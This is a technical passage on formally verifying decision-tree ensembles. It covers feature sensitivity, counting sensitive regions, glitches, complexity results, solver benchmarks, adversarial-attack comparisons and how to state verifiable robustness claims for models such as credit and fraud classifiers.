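Changing a feature can flip the class by moving the predicted probability only from 51% to 49%, but an auditor may care more about larger changes. Ahmad and colleagues therefore define a version of the problem with a margin p. The two inputs must still differ only in the chosen features, but one must have a predicted probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. For a boosted model that converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, one score must be at least ln((0.5 + p)/(0.5 − p)) and the other at most minus that amount. With p = 0.15, the limits are about +0.62 and −0.62.

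In one example, a model that recommends television shows gives one pair of inputs scores of −1.1 and 0.7 and another pair scores of 10.1 and −9.9. Both pairs count at p = 0.15, but only the second counts at p = 0.2, because a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of about 67%.

Their tool, SensPB, encodes the question as pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between weighted sums of yes/no variables. Each of the two inputs has one variable per threshold, and the inputs share the values for every feature that must stay the same. The tool rounds the leaf values so that it cannot miss a pair. A "not sensitive" answer is therefore always correct, but a pair it reports may fall slightly short of the margin.

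The table gives average times per feature for some of the models, with a limit of one hour per feature. The comparison tools are a general-purpose logical solver (SMT) and Veritas, the search program by Devos, Meert and Davis.

| Model | Trees | Depth | SensPB | SMT | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 5.8 s | 57 s | 198 s |
| Cod-RNA | 80 | 4 | 8.3 s | 106 s | 346 s |
| MNIST, two digits | 50 | 6 | 14.9 s | over an hour | over an hour |
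| Higgs | 100 | 8 | 1,188 s | over an hour | over an hour |
| Synthetic data | 200 | 6 | 16.5 s | over an hour | not tested |

SensPB also reached the time limit for some features of the Higgs model. The comparison with Veritas is not quite fair, because Veritas had to find the largest possible difference between two scores, which is more than a yes/no answer requires.

Varshney and colleagues later returned to integer programming, the approach of Kantchelian and colleagues, and made it faster by using the fact that some leaves don't affect the difference between the two inputs' scores. If no test on the path to a leaf involves the chosen feature, either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does, so the leaf's value cancels out. Although the problem is NP-hard, their tool, SViM, gave exact answers to all 1,290 test questions about binary models with between 4 and 800 trees. With the same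 limit of an hour per question, SensPB failed to finish 205 and the original integer program 153.

### From existence to counting

One pair of inputs is enough to make an ensemble sensitive to a feature, so the answer "sensitive" doesn't distinguish a feature that matters in a small part of the input space from one that matters almost everywhere. To tell them apart, we have to count how many such pairs there are.

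Every problem in NP has a counting version, in which the task is to count the short proofs that the answer is "yes". For 3-SAT, this means counting the satisfying assignments. These counting problems make up the class #P, and the hardest of them are #P-complete. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because the answer is "yes" exactly when the count is above zero.

Bassan and colleagues study a counting problem about a single prediction: if some features keep their values and the others vary freely, what share of the resulting inputs keep the same class? For one tree with yes/no features, this takes polynomial time to compute. A leaf that is compatible with the fixed values and whose path tests t free features receives 1/2ᵗ of the inputs, so the answer is the sum of these shares over the leaves with the right class. For example, if a tree grants a loan when x₁ is "yes", and otherwise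 only when x₂ is "yes", then with both features free it grants the loan for ½ + ¼ = ¾ of the inputs.

For an ensemble, the problem is #P-complete, even with trees of constant size. It is hard because the positive inputs of the ensemble of clause trees are exactly the formula's satisfying assignments.

Bassan and colleagues also list the counting problem as #P-complete for a single linear model. An ensemble of stumps on yes/no features is a linear model, because each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. Counting is therefore hard for ensembles of stumps too, although their robustness in L∞ is easy to check.

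Counting the inputs that a chosen feature can flip is no easier. In Ahmad and colleagues' reduction, each satisfying assignment of the original formula gives two such inputs, one for each value of z. The small formula in the table has two satisfying assignments, so z can flip four of the eight inputs.

### Counting regions in practice

In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) count regions instead of inputs, since numeric features allow infinitely many inputs. All the thresholds together divide the input space into these regions. In the lending model, income has thresholds at 1, 4 and 6 and savings has one at 4, which makes eight regions. Changing savings alone can flip the class in the two regions with incomes between 1 and 4, while changing income alone can flip it in all eight.

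Their definition counts a region if changing the chosen features can move the score by more than a set amount, and it limits how many thresholds the change may cross. The method has three steps:

- It takes each pair of permitted settings of the chosen features and removes the branches of every tree that those settings rule out.
- It subtracts the two versions of each tree from each other and adds up the differences in a decision diagram, a graph that merges identical branches. The diagram shows for which values of the other features the score moves far enough.
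- It combines the results for all the pairs. It cannot simply add the counts, because a region may qualify through more than one pair.

To avoid double counting, the program, XCount, keeps a random sample of the regions found so far. Before it processes a new pair, it deletes from the sample any region it would find again from this pair. If the sample grows too large, the program discards each region with probability one half and halves the sampling rate. At the end, it estimates the number of regions by dividing the sample size by the sampling rate. For example, 5,000 sampled regions at a rate of 1/64 give an estimate of 320,000. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ.

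This guarantee doesn't make the problem easy, because an estimate within 10% of the true count is zero only when the count is zero, so computing one also solves the NP-complete problem. In the worst case, the decision diagrams become too large to build.

Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 questions about models with 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. XCount solved 1,552 of them. The best general-purpose counter, Ganak, solved 721, and a single decision diagram for the whole ensemble solved 153. Where the exact count was available, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it. However, XCount solved fewer than half of the questions about models with more than 400 thresholds, so counting is practical only for much smaller models than answering the yes/no question is.

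The counts can help compare models. Naik and colleagues trained models on census data with four strengths of L1 regularisation, which penalises large leaf values. Stronger regularisation left accuracy almost unchanged but tended to reduce the number of sensitive regions.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. With ε = 0.1, an estimate of 0.85% would show, at the chosen confidence, that the true figure is below 0.95%, while an estimate of 0.95% would not establish whether the model meets the limit. This percentage counts regions, and the percentage of people affected can be different. In the lending model, savings matter in a quarter of the regions, but they can change the decision for half of all applicants if half have incomes between 1 and 4.

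### Glitches

A feature may legitimately affect a decision, but a model's behavior is suspicious if a small increase in the feature flips the output and a further small increase flips it back. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* defines a glitch as three inputs that differ in only one feature, where the output at the middle value is higher than at both outer values or lower than at both. Its magnitude is the smaller of the two jumps in output, divided by the distance between the outer inputs.

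The lending model has a glitch for applicants with savings of 6. The score is +1 at an income of 4, +4 at an income of 5, and +1 again at an income just above 6. The score changes by 3 each time, and the lowest and highest incomes are just over 2 apart, so the glitch's magnitude is just under 1.5. All three applicants still get the loan.

A more worrying example comes from a model that predicts whether a breast tumour is malignant. One of its features measures concave points in the outlines of cells. With the other features fixed, values of 0.0507, 0.0526 and 0.0539 gave predicted probabilities of 80%, 29% and 71%. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly.

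The paper proves that if a model's output never changes by more than L times the change in the input, no glitch has a magnitude above L/2. This bound does not help with tree ensembles, because their outputs jump at thresholds. The paper also states that a glitch requires thresholds in two different trees, but its proof shows only that it requires two different thresholds. Tree B in the lending model has a glitch by itself, since its output goes from −2 to +2 and then to −1 as income rises.

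Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch above a given magnitude is NP-complete, even for trees with four levels of splits. The reduction turns each of the m clauses of a 3-SAT formula into two trees and adds a feature r. When r is low, the first tree of each pair outputs 1 if its clause is true, and the second outputs 0. When r is high, their outputs are swapped, and in between, both output 0. As r rises, the score therefore goes from s to 0 and back to s, where s is the number of true clauses. The gap between the low and high ranges is 1 − ε, with ε below 1/m, so the magnitude can exceed m only if all m clauses are true. Reducing from MAX-2-SAT instead, and requiring k true clauses rather than all m, would extend the result to three levels.

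In experiments, an integer-programming solver found at least one glitch in each of 15 models, which had between 4 and 1,000 trees. The search counted any glitch with a magnitude above 0.001, so many of these glitches may be harmless. Finding the largest glitch was harder, and the solver reached its 5,000-second limit on five models.

### "This feature never changes the decision"

If a complete verifier finds that a credit model is not sensitive to sex, any two possible applicants who differ only in recorded sex receive the same decision. As with robustness, there may be no short proof of this, so anyone confirming it may have to repeat the computation.

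Adding a margin weakens the claim. At p = 0.15, a model passes even if changing the applicant's sex lowers the predicted probability of repayment from 60% to 40%, reversing the decision.

The claim also concerns only the recorded feature. A model that never tests sex is insensitive to it by definition, but it may still treat men and women differently through occupation or working hours. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity is only one of many competing definitions of fairness.

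Conversely, a sensitive model may never treat a real applicant differently because of the feature, since the pair of inputs may be unlike anyone who would apply. Varshney and colleagues show two images of meaningless blobs that a digit classifier labels 3 and 8. To find more realistic pairs, they favour feature values that are common in the data, treating the features as independent. This could still produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, because both values are common separately. They also exclude boxes that contain no training data, which can rule out such combinations. Using both methods reduced the average distance from the pair to the nearest data point from 0.57 to 0.17. If a search with these exclusions finds nothing, the model may still be sensitive for unusual applicants.

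We can often estimate how many real applicants a feature affects by running the easy check on a random sample of them. If the feature cannot flip the decision for any of 3,000 randomly chosen applicants, we can be 95% confident that it can do so for fewer than 0.1% of the population they came from, but we cannot conclude that the share is zero.

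## What can be claimed about a real tabular model

We cannot predict from the hardness proofs alone how long an exact check will take on a particular credit or fraud model, so researchers have to measure it.

### How long exact methods take

Most of them use the integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues. It has a yes/no variable for each threshold, recording whether the changed input lies below it, and a variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the input reaches that leaf (the leaf is then "active") and 0 otherwise. Linear constraints keep the threshold variables consistent, so that an income below 4 is also below 6. They also ensure that each tree has exactly one active leaf and that this leaf agrees with the tests on its path. Another constraint requires the active leaves' values to add up to a score of the other class. The solver then minimises the size of the change. It first lets the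 yes/no variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on r*. It then fixes one variable at 0 and then at 1, solves both versions, and repeats this with further variables, dropping any branch whose lower bound is at least the distance to the closest adversarial input found so far. When no branches are left, the distance to the closest adversarial input found is r*.

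Chen and colleagues timed this method in 2019 on boosted models, with every feature scaled to between 0 and 1 and distances measured in L∞. They compared it with their own lower bound, which they compute by listing cliques within small groups of trees.

| Data | Trees | Depth | Average r* | Exact time per input | Clique bound as share of r* | Time for clique bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 6 | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 99% | 0.001 s |
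| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 0.049 | 0.061 s | 86% | 0.018 s |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.057 | 23 s | 81% | 0.59 s |
| Web spam | 100 | 8 | 0.00076 | 47 s | 66% | 0.40 s |
| Forest cover | 80 per class | 8 | 0.028 | 355 s | 79% | 3.4 s |
| HIGGS (physics) | 300 | 8 | 0.0028 | 68 min | 79% | 1.29 s |

On the two medical models, the exact method is fast enough that a bound is unnecessary. On HIGGS, it was so slow that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50 inputs. Checking all 500,000 HIGGS test inputs one after another at these speeds would take about 65 years with the exact method and about a week with the clique bound.

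The hour per input on HIGGS is weaker evidence of exponential growth than it looks. Letting all the yes/no variables take fractional values turns the program into a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Chen and colleagues also ran this version, which took 50 minutes on HIGGS and gave a lower bound only an eighth as large as r*. Much of the hour therefore seems to come from the program's size.

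Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) timed the same boosted models again in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*. The exact method took 52 minutes per input on HIGGS in L∞ and 25 minutes in L1, and it was slower in L∞ than in L1 on all nine standard models. The theory for stumps suggests the opposite, since L∞ is easy and L1 is NP-hard. They also trained a random forest on HIGGS with the same number of trees and depth. The exact method took 21 seconds per input on the forest, about 150 times less than on the boosted model.

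Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*) trained random forests of 5 to 125 trees, with depths from 3 to 9, on census incomes (the Adult dataset), German credit records, online payment fraud and radar signals (Ionosphere). For each forest, they searched for the L∞ radius at which attacks lower its accuracy by about a tenth, and recorded the solver's total time. The time grew "exponentially or with some large polynomial" in both the depth and the number of trees, but they tested only five values of each, too few to tell which. Cutting the number of trees to a tenth made the search between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster, so growth in the number of trees ranged from linear to faster than cubic.

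In a second experiment, Gerlach and colleagues found boosted models about ten times faster to check than forests, the opposite of the HIGGS result. But they let an automatic search choose the size of each model, used a different solver and tested only whether an adversarial input exists within a fixed radius. Neither result supports a general rule about which kind of ensemble is easier to check.

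Recent work has concentrated on better solvers. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine et al., 2026) compared four kinds on ten tabular datasets, including Adult and German credit, by using them to find the smallest change that gives a person the desired decision. Constraint programming, which explores combinations of discrete values and rules out inconsistent ones as it goes, did best overall. It needs only one variable per numerical feature, to represent which interval between thresholds contains the value. Solvers for logical formulas did particularly well on medium-sized forests in which each tree has one vote. Integer programming remained competitive for some models whose trees output scores, especially if the user builds the program once and reuses it for many inputs.

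The newest results for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees are about fast certificates. *CERBO* (2026) studies recourse, meaning changes that would get a rejected applicant accepted. On XGBoost and LightGBM models, a search found recourse for 9% to 73% of rejected people, depending on the model and data. The paper's certifier could guarantee that recourse existed for only 0.1% to 23%. On models trained for the purpose, the certifier took less than 2 milliseconds per person, while an exact program took 0.9 to 4.1 seconds.

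Splitting a verification question into parts can save more time than using a better solver. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks a 100-tree model that predicts whether the ground will shift sideways in an earthquake. One requirement was that stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk. Checking this for the whole ensemble took 480 seconds. Checking each tree separately took less than a second per tree. This was sufficient because the ensemble adds up the trees' outputs, and a sum of non-decreasing functions is also non-decreasing. If one tree had failed, the separate checks would have been inconclusive, since the other trees might have compensated for it.

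### Do solvers make the hardness irrelevant?

Solvers can check many models in practice. The solver took a fraction of a second on the small medical models and under a minute on 1,000 shallow trees. The integer program of Varshney and colleagues also solved all their test cases on the sensitivity of two-class models.

But a solver that succeeds on one model may not finish on another. Kantchelian and colleagues solved an ordinary boosted model of 1,000 trees with a maximum depth of 4, then trained a more robust version by adding adversarial inputs to the training data in every round. The new model also had 1,000 trees, but with a maximum depth of 6, and the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. More time doesn't always help, as Calzavara and colleagues found when they raised SILVA's time limit from three minutes to ten.

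Robust training does not always have this effect. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the solver ran faster on the robustly trained version for five of the nine models and slower for the other four. Anyone planning an exact check therefore has to try it on their own model and decide in advance how to handle inputs that the solver cannot finish within the time limit.

### How close a fast attack comes

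An attacker doesn't have to compute r*. Suppose that r* is 0.030 for some transaction and that a fraudster can change the input by up to 0.040. An attack that finds an adversarial input at a distance of 0.036 is good enough, and the fraudster gains nothing by proving that 0.030 is the minimum.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues is fast because it moves from leaf to leaf. It starts from a random input of the other class. Each step moves to the input closest to the original among those that reach a different leaf in only one tree and still have the other class. If several trees share a threshold, a step can change the leaves in those trees together. The attack stops when no such move brings it closer to the original input. The published version runs this from 20 starting points and keeps the best result.

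The table gives average L∞ distances for boosted models. The lower bounds come from earlier verification methods, which Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison. HopSkipJump is an attack that uses only the predicted classes.

| Data | Lower bound | r* | Leaf attack | HopSkipJump | Time for r* | Time for leaf attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.256 | 0.013 s | 0.001 s |
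| Diabetes | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.078 | 0.084 s | 0.002 s |
| Web spam | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 27.5 s | 0.051 s |
| Forest cover | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.074 | 10 min | 0.038 s |
| HIGGS | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 52 min | 0.036 s |

On these five datasets the leaf attack's average was at most 25% above r*. On HIGGS the two averages are equal after rounding, so the true gap could be almost 30%. The attack was about 87,000 times faster there than computing r*. Its worst result was on images of clothing, where the average was 2.15 times r*. On random forests the average was never more than 17% above r*. The gap for a single input can be larger than these averages.

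r* is provably hard to approximate in the worst case, but an attack could still nearly always find an adversarial input at a distance close to r* on the models people train. The hardness mainly affects the defender, who has to rule out every adversarial input.

Weaker attacks can make a model look far more robust than it is. On web spam, HopSkipJump's average was 29 times r*. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) retrained an XGBoost phishing detector on inputs altered by Square Attack, a random search, and the detector's robustness score against that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755. The higher score could mean that r* increased or only that the attack became less effective. On a second dataset, of network intrusions, scores against two other attacks also rose, which makes a real improvement more likely but doesn't prove one.

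Newer comparisons also show that the quality of the answer depends on the method. According to Khouna and colleagues, heuristics for finding the smallest input change that alters a decision regularly overshoot the minimum, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. This is a serious fault in advice to loan applicants, who may be told to change much more than necessary.

*Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) speeds up two existing search methods by a factor of 7.7 on average, and up to 35. Adversarial inputs for a given model tend to alter the same few features. On web spam and digit images, fewer than 10% of the features were altered in more than 5% of the adversarial inputs. The method therefore holds the other features fixed, which removes many branches from the trees, and searches the smaller model. Any adversarial input it finds also works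 on the full model. If it finds none, there might still be one that alters a fixed feature, so a complete search must then go back to the full model.

### Reading bounds and timeouts

Papers report robustness in several forms, which prove different things:

| Result | What it proves |
|---|---|
| r* = 0.05 for an input | No smaller change flips the class, and some change of this size, or just above it, does |
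| Certified lower bound of 0.04 | No change below 0.04 flips the class, but r* may be much larger |
| Attack at distance 0.06 | r* is at most 0.06, but may be much smaller |
| 80% of test inputs certified at radius ε | At least 80% of these inputs are robust at ε |
| 95% of test inputs survive an attack at radius ε | At most 95% of these inputs are robust at ε |

A complete verifier with a time limit gives one of three answers for each input: robust, broken (with an adversarial input as proof) or unresolved. Suppose that out of 100 test inputs, it finds 80 robust and 5 broken, and leaves 15 unresolved. The share of robust inputs is then between 80%, if all 15 unresolved inputs are broken, and 95%, if none are.

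Leaving out the unresolved inputs and reporting 80 out of 85, or 94%, would be misleading. That share is accurate for the whole sample only if the unresolved inputs are robust about as often as the others, but the verifier ran out of time on them because they are difficult, and many may have an r* close to the radius. A shorter time limit could also raise the reported share. With a one-second limit, the verifier might have resolved only the 60 easiest inputs and found them all robust, and the reported share would have been 100%.

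The interval applies only to these 100 inputs. If they are a random sample of a bank's applicants, allowing for sampling error at the usual 95% level widens the interval for all applicants to roughly 71% to 98%. More computing time can narrow it by resolving more inputs, but reducing the sampling error requires a larger sample.

A solver that stops early usually still has a lower bound on r* and an adversarial input that gives an upper bound. If the lower bound is above ε, the input is robust, and if the adversarial input is within ε, it is not robust. The input is unresolved only when ε lies between the two bounds. The search by Devos and colleagues produces such bounds continuously. On digit images, it closed the gap in 99% of cases by finding an adversarial input at one distance and proving that none existed at a slightly smaller one, with a single whole number of grey levels in between.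 The model had 50 trees of depth 5 for each digit, and each step had a limit of ten seconds.

Comparing an upper bound for one model with an exact value for another can also mislead. For their hardened model, Kantchelian and colleagues used the closest adversarial inputs the solver found within an hour. In L1, L2 and L∞, the distances to these inputs were smaller than the ordinary model's exact r*. The hardened model's true r* can be no larger than these distances, which proves that hardening made the model less robust in those norms. In L0, they concluded that the hardened model was more robust than the best of its rivals, a support vector machine. This is plausible but not proven, because both figures were upper bounds.

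### Rounding and solver tolerance

A proof about the trees as mathematical functions may not hold for the program that evaluates them. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of binary digits and round after each operation, so a sum can depend on the precision used and the order of its terms. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), which is about neural networks, gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The result is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. If three trees output 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, and a program adds them in that order, the score is positive in 64-bit arithmetic and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

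Leaf values are rarely that extreme, but small rounding errors add up. In 32-bit arithmetic, each addition can be off by about 0.000004 when the running total is between 64 and 128, so the error could reach 0.004 over 1,000 trees. An input whose true score is within 0.004 of zero might then get either class.

One solution is for the verifier to copy the deployed program exactly. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) does this for the libraries scikit-learn and CatBoost. It uses 32-bit numbers and sums the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees. A library that divides each output first may get a slightly different result. Alternatively, the verifier can prove a safety margin. If it proves that the score stays above 0.004 throughout the permitted region, rounding errors of up to 0.004 cannot change the class.

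Khouna and colleagues require the desired class to win by a small margin, so that the change they recommend does alter the decision. If the same program were used to check robustness, it could miss an adversarial input for which the wrong class wins by less than that margin. A robustness proof therefore has to count near-ties as possible attacks.

Computed distances also need care when the radius is small. An input sometimes has to go just past a threshold, so Kantchelian and colleagues add 0.0001, which is about the solver's numerical tolerance. This is negligible for digit images, where one grey level is about 0.004. But the radius Gerlach and colleagues chose for the payment-fraud data was only 0.000152. If a threshold were 0.0001 away, a program with the same allowance would calculate the distance as 0.0002 and wrongly treat the threshold as out of reach.

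Scikit-learn sends a value exactly at a threshold to the left and XGBoost sends it to the right, so a verifier written for one library can give wrong results for models from the other.

### What an exact claim has to state

"The model is 90% robust" could mean almost anything. A claim that someone else can check has to specify the following:

- **The model.** This means the exact file and the software that runs it, including its number format. Retraining on new data produces a different model, and the old result doesn't carry over.
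- **The norm and the radius.** A model can be robust in L∞ and fragile in L0, as the robustly trained stumps for breast-cancer data were.
- **The scaling of the features.** In the Adult data, ages run from 17 to 90 and capital gains from 0 to $99,999. If both are scaled to run from 0 to 1, an L∞ radius of 0.0033 allows capital gains to change by about $330 but age by only three months. Since the data record age in whole years, it cannot change at all.
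- **The treatment of categories.** If each occupation has its own yes/no feature, no L∞ radius below 0.5 allows a change of occupation. Gerlach and colleagues instead numbered the categories, which puts them on a line. With 14 occupations scaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbours are about 0.077 apart, so a radius of 0.08 allows a change to the next occupation on the list but not to the one after it.
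- **The permitted inputs.** A proof that covers impossible inputs, such as an applicant with two and a half children, still holds for the possible ones. An adversarial input, however, counts only if it is possible. If the verifier excluded unusual inputs, for instance with a model that detects outliers, the proof does not cover them.
- **Tolerances and rounding.** These include the solver's tolerance, any safety margin on the score and the precision of the search for r*. Ten halvings of the range from 0 to 1, for example, leave an interval about 0.001 wide, which is more than the average r* on web spam.
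- **The time limit,** with the number of inputs that reached it.
- **The inputs covered.** Most results concern a test set, and some count only inputs that the model classifies correctly to begin with. No model that uses both classes can be robust at every input if its features are continuous, because some inputs lie right next to the boundary between the classes. Claims about all inputs therefore have to be of another kind, for example that a feature never changes the decision.

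A bank might report that it tested one version of its credit model on 2,000 randomly chosen past applicants. It let income, savings and debt each change by up to 1% of their range in the training data, and kept all other features fixed. The verifier treated any score within 0.004 of zero as a possible change of decision and ran for at most a minute per applicant. It proved that the decision could not change for 1,600 applicants, found a change that reversed the decision for 100, and left 300 unresolved. The bank could claim that between 80% and 95% of these decisions are robust to such changes.
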